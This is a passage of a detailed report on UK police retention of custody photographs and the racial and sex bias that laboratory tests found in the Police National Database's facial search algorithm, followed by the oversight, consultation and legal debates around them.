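The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the PND's search algorithm, made by Cognitec. It published the results in December 2025. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search a gallery made up mostly of the 180,000 Met custody images.

In 3,513 searches, the gallery contained a picture of the volunteer, and the algorithm ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the gallery, so any candidate was a false match. The frequency of false matches depended on the threshold, the minimum similarity score for a candidate to appear. The table shows the percentage of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one false match, by the group of the person in the probe image.

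| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

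False matches were also more common among younger people. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches, but the algorithm missed 8% of all the people in the gallery and 13% of the Black people in it.

These errors put people in the gallery at risk, not the unknown person in the probe. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top false match if probe images reflected the ethnicity and sex of people police arrest. With no threshold, 4% would be Black women and 47% white men. With a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 9% and 29%. The laboratory found that the mix of people in the probe images could matter more than bias in the algorithm. Policing patterns therefore also affect whose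 pictures come up.

Real searches are probably harder than the test. The volunteers' pictures were mostly clear, whereas CCTV images are often poor. The PND gallery is also about 100 times larger than the test's, which gives the software many more chances to match a stranger who looks similar. However, the test did not measure how many false matches officers would catch.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. But the Home Office has said that, at the operational setting, the algorithm finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office described the problem as limited to certain circumstances.

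Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, the council raised the threshold in response, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing possible matches from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be from 14,000 to 3,500. The forces' complaint had some basis, since some of the lost matches would have been correct, but the council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias.

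The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite regular contact. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. The PND ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the company said later versions had much less bias.

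### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from PND facial searches as of November 2025. A case became public within months. Thames Valley Police had searched the PND for a man wanted for burglary. The software returned a picture of Alvi Choudhury, who was not the burglar, and officers arrested him. His solicitor, Gould, wrote in *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026) that the photograph was the only thing linking Choudhury to the crime.

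Police had the photograph from an earlier arrest. Choudhury told the Guardian, which Gould quotes, that someone attacked him on a night out in 2021, while he was at university in Portsmouth, and that police wrongly arrested him. They released him and took no further action.

Choudhury could have applied for deletion as soon as that case ended, with a presumption in his favour, but according to Gould nobody had told him this. Without an application, the first scheduled review would have been in 2027 at the earliest, or in 2031 if police had classed the allegation as more serious. The burglary arrest came more than four years after the Portsmouth case ended, so even a force that followed the retention rules could have had his picture. Under PoFA, police would have had to delete his DNA and fingerprints from the 2021 arrest within three years, unless a judge had granted an extension.

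Automatic deletion would have prevented this match. Better checks by the operator and the investigating officer, whose job was to catch such mistakes, might also have prevented it.

### The planned national facial matching service

The Home Office plans to move police searches to a new national facial matching service that uses an algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and gallery images as the test of Cognitec's algorithm. Across a range of thresholds, Idemia's algorithm found every person who was in the gallery and returned no false matches. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. The result is much better than Cognitec's, but the test was relatively easy, and a threshold that works perfectly on 180,000 images may not do so on 19 million.

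The department expected to begin operational testing in early 2026. That November, inspectors still reported bias in the algorithm police were using.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the results will guide the new service's settings and operator training. It does not set a retention period for the images or say whether the service will receive case outcomes. Without case outcomes, the new service would be no better than the PND at identifying which photographs show unconvicted people.

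## The commissioners' criticism and the government's answers

Five Biometrics Commissioners have raised concerns about custody images since 2014. None could order a force to delete an image, because the Commissioner's statutory remit covers only DNA and fingerprints.

### The Commissioner's powers over DNA and fingerprints

Francesca Whitelaw, a barrister who was interim Commissioner from July to October 2025, described how those powers were used in the *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* (2026). Police can keep the biometrics of someone they consider a national security risk, but the Commissioner reviews each decision. Whitelaw reviewed 136 decisions, approved 115, challenged 17 and ordered deletion in the other four.

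The Commissioner also decides whether police may keep the DNA and fingerprints of someone they arrested for a qualifying offence but never charged. To keep them for the three years PoFA allows, the force must apply under section 63G of PACE, and the person can object. Forces made 221 applications in 2024, 41 of them about children. A child should have the support of an appropriate adult, but Whitelaw learned that at least one force told this adult only that it had applied, not what the allegations were.

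The force can keep a photograph from the same arrest without applying, and the person has to apply to have it deleted. Police make few section 63G applications, which suggests that they rarely think an uncharged person's DNA and fingerprints are worth the work of applying. If they had to apply to keep photographs too, they might do so more often, because photographs have more uses, but probably not for most of those they now hold.

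### MacGregor, Wiles and the presumption of deletion

Alastair MacGregor, the first Commissioner, warned about the PND's new facial search in his first annual report. When he complained of government inaction in his second report, the Home Office had still not published its review.

His successor, Paul Wiles, criticised the review within weeks of its publication in February 2017. According to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner criticizes plans for custody images database*, he said the public was entitled to more "independent oversight, transparency and assurance". He objected that the Home Office had left the police to govern the new process.

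Wiles also called for a "presumption of deletion", although the Home Office already claimed to have one. In *Government publishes Custody Image Review* (2017), it had announced that unconvicted people would have a right to request deletion of their image, with "a general presumption that it must be removed". This presumption took effect only when the person applied or at the first scheduled review, six or ten years later. Wiles instead wanted police to have to prove why they needed to keep an image, according to UKAuthority's *Civil libertarians and LibDems get behind biometrics commissioner*.

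Wiles's version would have required the Met to justify keeping a photograph of someone like RMC even if her solicitors had not written to ask for its deletion. He also expected it to make deletion faster and cheaper, which is plausible for new images because officers would not have to consider a separate application from each person. It is less plausible for old images, because most forces could not tell from their own systems which people had been convicted.

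Press reports oversimplified the disagreement. UKAuthority wrote that the Home Office had proposed only that forces consider requests, omitting the presumption in the applicant's favour. The Independent wrote that the court had ruled in 2012 that the mass retention of custody images was unlawful, but the court had declared only one force's policy unlawful.

The Home Office replied to Wiles in September 2017 and kept deletion on application. Wiles returned to the subject in later annual reports.

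### Sampson's inspections and estimate

The 2017 regime depends on scheduled reviews to protect people who never apply for deletion. Fraser Sampson, who became Commissioner in 2021, found that 11 of the 17 forces his office inspected did not proactively review and delete custody images. The other 26 territorial forces in England and Wales may have done better. But in those 11, an unconvicted person who did not apply had no dependable route to deletion, despite the guidance on reviews after six or ten years.

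In October 2023, the month he left office, Sampson estimated that police held well over three million images that they should have deleted. He could not have counted them, because forces generally do not record case outcomes alongside the photographs. His estimate is still the best-known figure for the size of the problem, and the government has not published a better one.

Police had told Sampson that the PND could not delete images in bulk. He argued that they could not use the limits of their own database to avoid a legal duty. The High Court's approach in 2012 supports him. Lord Justice Richards gave the Met time to change its policy, but he expected this to take months, and police have since had more than a decade to change the database.

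### The deletion programme and the number of applications

The police and the Home Office started their national programme on custody images in the same month that Sampson left. Tony Eastaugh, the next Commissioner, covered its first six months in an annual report published in December 2024. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, he wrote that forces were still keeping and using images of people who had "never subsequently been charged or summonsed", possibly including for facial recognition. He added that work was under way to make retention proportionate and lawful.

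That work has been slow. In February 2026 the current Commissioner, William Webster, said police were still looking at ways to manage retention. Bot Mutiny reports that, nine months later, inspectors found forces had kept images they should have deleted and warned that this could damage public confidence. There appears to be no published figure for how many images the programme has deleted, so it is impossible to tell whether the number of unconvicted people on the PND has risen or fallen since 2023.

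Figures on applications are almost as scarce. The Press Association's 2017 survey of 37 forces still seems to be the only national count. Those forces granted 34 requests in about eight months, so at the same rate all 43 forces would have granted around 60 a year. Applications can help individuals but cannot clear the database, because even if the number granted each year had since risen a thousandfold, and each successful request removed one image, deleting three million images would take 50 years.

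### The vacancy

Eastaugh left in August 2024, and the post stayed empty until July 2025. The previous government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have abolished the post and moved its biometric casework to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, but the bill fell when Parliament broke up for the 2024 election.

The Commissioner's post was vacant when police chiefs learned of the bias in the PND's search algorithm, and when they raised the matching threshold and then reversed the decision.

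It also weakened the oversight of DNA and fingerprints. About 550 national security decisions were waiting when Whitelaw took over, and the backlog had grown to 677 by the end of October 2025. Some of the authorisations were about to expire, and the computer system deletes the biometrics when they do. Officials had to find a way to send these cases back to chief officers so that police would not lose material they might still need. DNA and fingerprints are therefore deleted unless someone acts to keep them, even for people whom police consider a threat to national security, whereas photographs of people never charged with anything are kept unless someone acts to delete them.

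Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling, became Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner on 1 November 2025. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* noted that Whitelaw had held only the biometrics role, leaving the surveillance camera role vacant throughout.

### The 2025–26 consultation

A month after Webster's appointment, the government began consulting on a new law. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office accepted that the rules on facial images left more room for discretion than those on DNA and fingerprints and had no specific statutory oversight. It said the new framework "must therefore clearly set out" when police can take, retain and use such images.

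The Home Office also accepted that a facial search could interfere with the privacy of other people whose pictures were in the database. This was a considerable change from 2017, when it defended weaker rules for photographs by arguing that such images were less intrusive than DNA and fingerprints.

Yet none of the consultation's 17 questions was about whether police should delete the images of unconvicted people. The closest was about whether the seriousness of harm should affect how police "acquire, retain, and use" biometrics. In the survey results included in the document, 81% of 3,920 adults thought it always or usually acceptable for police to use facial recognition after an event, but the results were broken down by offence and type of technology, not by whose photographs police were searching.

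Police have also found new uses for the photographs. By December 2025, two forces had a mobile app that let officers check a person's face in the street against custody images. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* that custody images also supply the watchlists for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people.

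Webster called a clear legal basis for acquiring, using and retaining facial images "vital". He noted his predecessors' concern and said the legislation would be the perfect time to put the retention of custody images on a statutory footing. He did not call current retention unlawful or ask for automatic deletion, so he did not go as far as Sampson on this point.

His proposals for the new regulator could matter more. He wanted it to inspect forces, issue compliance orders, prosecute if necessary, and oversee the parts of PACE that deal with biometrics. Section 64A, which lets police take and keep custody photographs, is in the part of the Act he named. If Parliament adopted his proposal and counted photographs as biometrics, the regulator could make forces follow rules on deleting them, which no Biometrics Commissioner has been able to do.

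### What the government has promised

In April 2026 an MP asked the Home Office what it thought of a statutory requirement to delete custody images when no charge or conviction follows. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, did not give a view. In her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Police Custody* (2026), she said that the existing code and guidance required forces to keep images only where necessary and proportionate, and that people could apply for deletion if they believed retention was unnecessary. She did not mention that unconvicted applicants have a presumption of deletion, so her description made the right sound weaker than it is.

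Jones said that the government intended to introduce a framework "covering biometric retention rules". This is the clearest promise so far, but it does not specify how long police could keep an unconvicted person's image or whether deletion would be automatic. Three weeks later she answered a question about people with spent convictions for minor crimes. In that reply, also on Parallel Parliament, she promised a framework for the use of biometrics but did not mention retention rules.

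The government responded to the consultation on 4 November 2026. It had received 1,261 submissions online and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and planned to legislate through the Police Reform Bill. The Home Office promised specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

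The department gave more detail in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It promised a statutory code of practice, independent testing for bias, and a requirement that police use of facial recognition be proportionate and intelligence-led. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Forces could adopt a new search algorithm from 2027. These measures would govern how police search custody images, but the announcement included no commitment to delete any of them.

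Webster welcomed the plans on 17 November in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He listed several points on which the government had not given enough detail, including the measures of necessity and proportionality, the regulator's resources, and what Parliament would put in the Act and what in the code. He did not list custody images. The bill had not yet reached Parliament and could still include a deletion rule, but the government had not publicly committed to one.

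Until the new body exists, the Information Commissioner's Office is the regulator with the strongest powers. It can issue enforcement notices and fines for breaches of data protection law. In August 2026 it urged police to follow its recommendations on managing data in facial recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). It is unclear whether the recommendations cover how long forces keep custody images.

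### Whether current retention is unlawful

The government first points to the limits of the 2012 declaration. The Home Office said in the 2017 review that the court had found it unlawful to retain unconvicted people's images under a Met policy that followed MoPI. That policy has since been replaced, and unconvicted people who apply to have their images deleted now have a presumption in their favour. Richards had accepted that fixed retention periods could be lawful and had not required automatic deletion. No court appears to have ruled on the new regime.

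Sampson replied that police still held millions of images unlawfully. The Science and Technology Committee was more cautious in 2018, when it asked only for the government's legal reasoning. In the 2012 case, Liberty pointed to a lack of evidence that unconvicted people are more likely to be involved in future crime, and this point also applies to the new regime.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all the images alike. The government's position is weakest on images that forces have kept past a scheduled review date without reviewing them, and Sampson's inspections suggest that there are many of these. The government's defence depends on the guidance, which these forces have not followed. The Data Protection Act 2018 also requires police to keep personal data no longer than necessary and to set time limits for reviewing whether they still need it.

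The law is less clear on images that have not reached their first review and whose subjects have never asked for deletion. The force may have followed the guidance exactly, and the government can argue that these people have a remedy they have not used. But the remedy is weaker if hardly anyone knows about it, and for anyone who does not use it, the court's objections largely remain: the police keep images too long and do not distinguish between convicted and unconvicted people. The 2012 court also did not consider national facial search, which arguably makes keeping a photograph more intrusive now than it was then. The government could well lose a challenge over these images too, though this is less certain than for images that forces have failed to review.

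Sampson's estimate does not show how many of the images are overdue for review. If most are, police could remedy much of the problem by following the existing guidance; otherwise, the rules would have to change.
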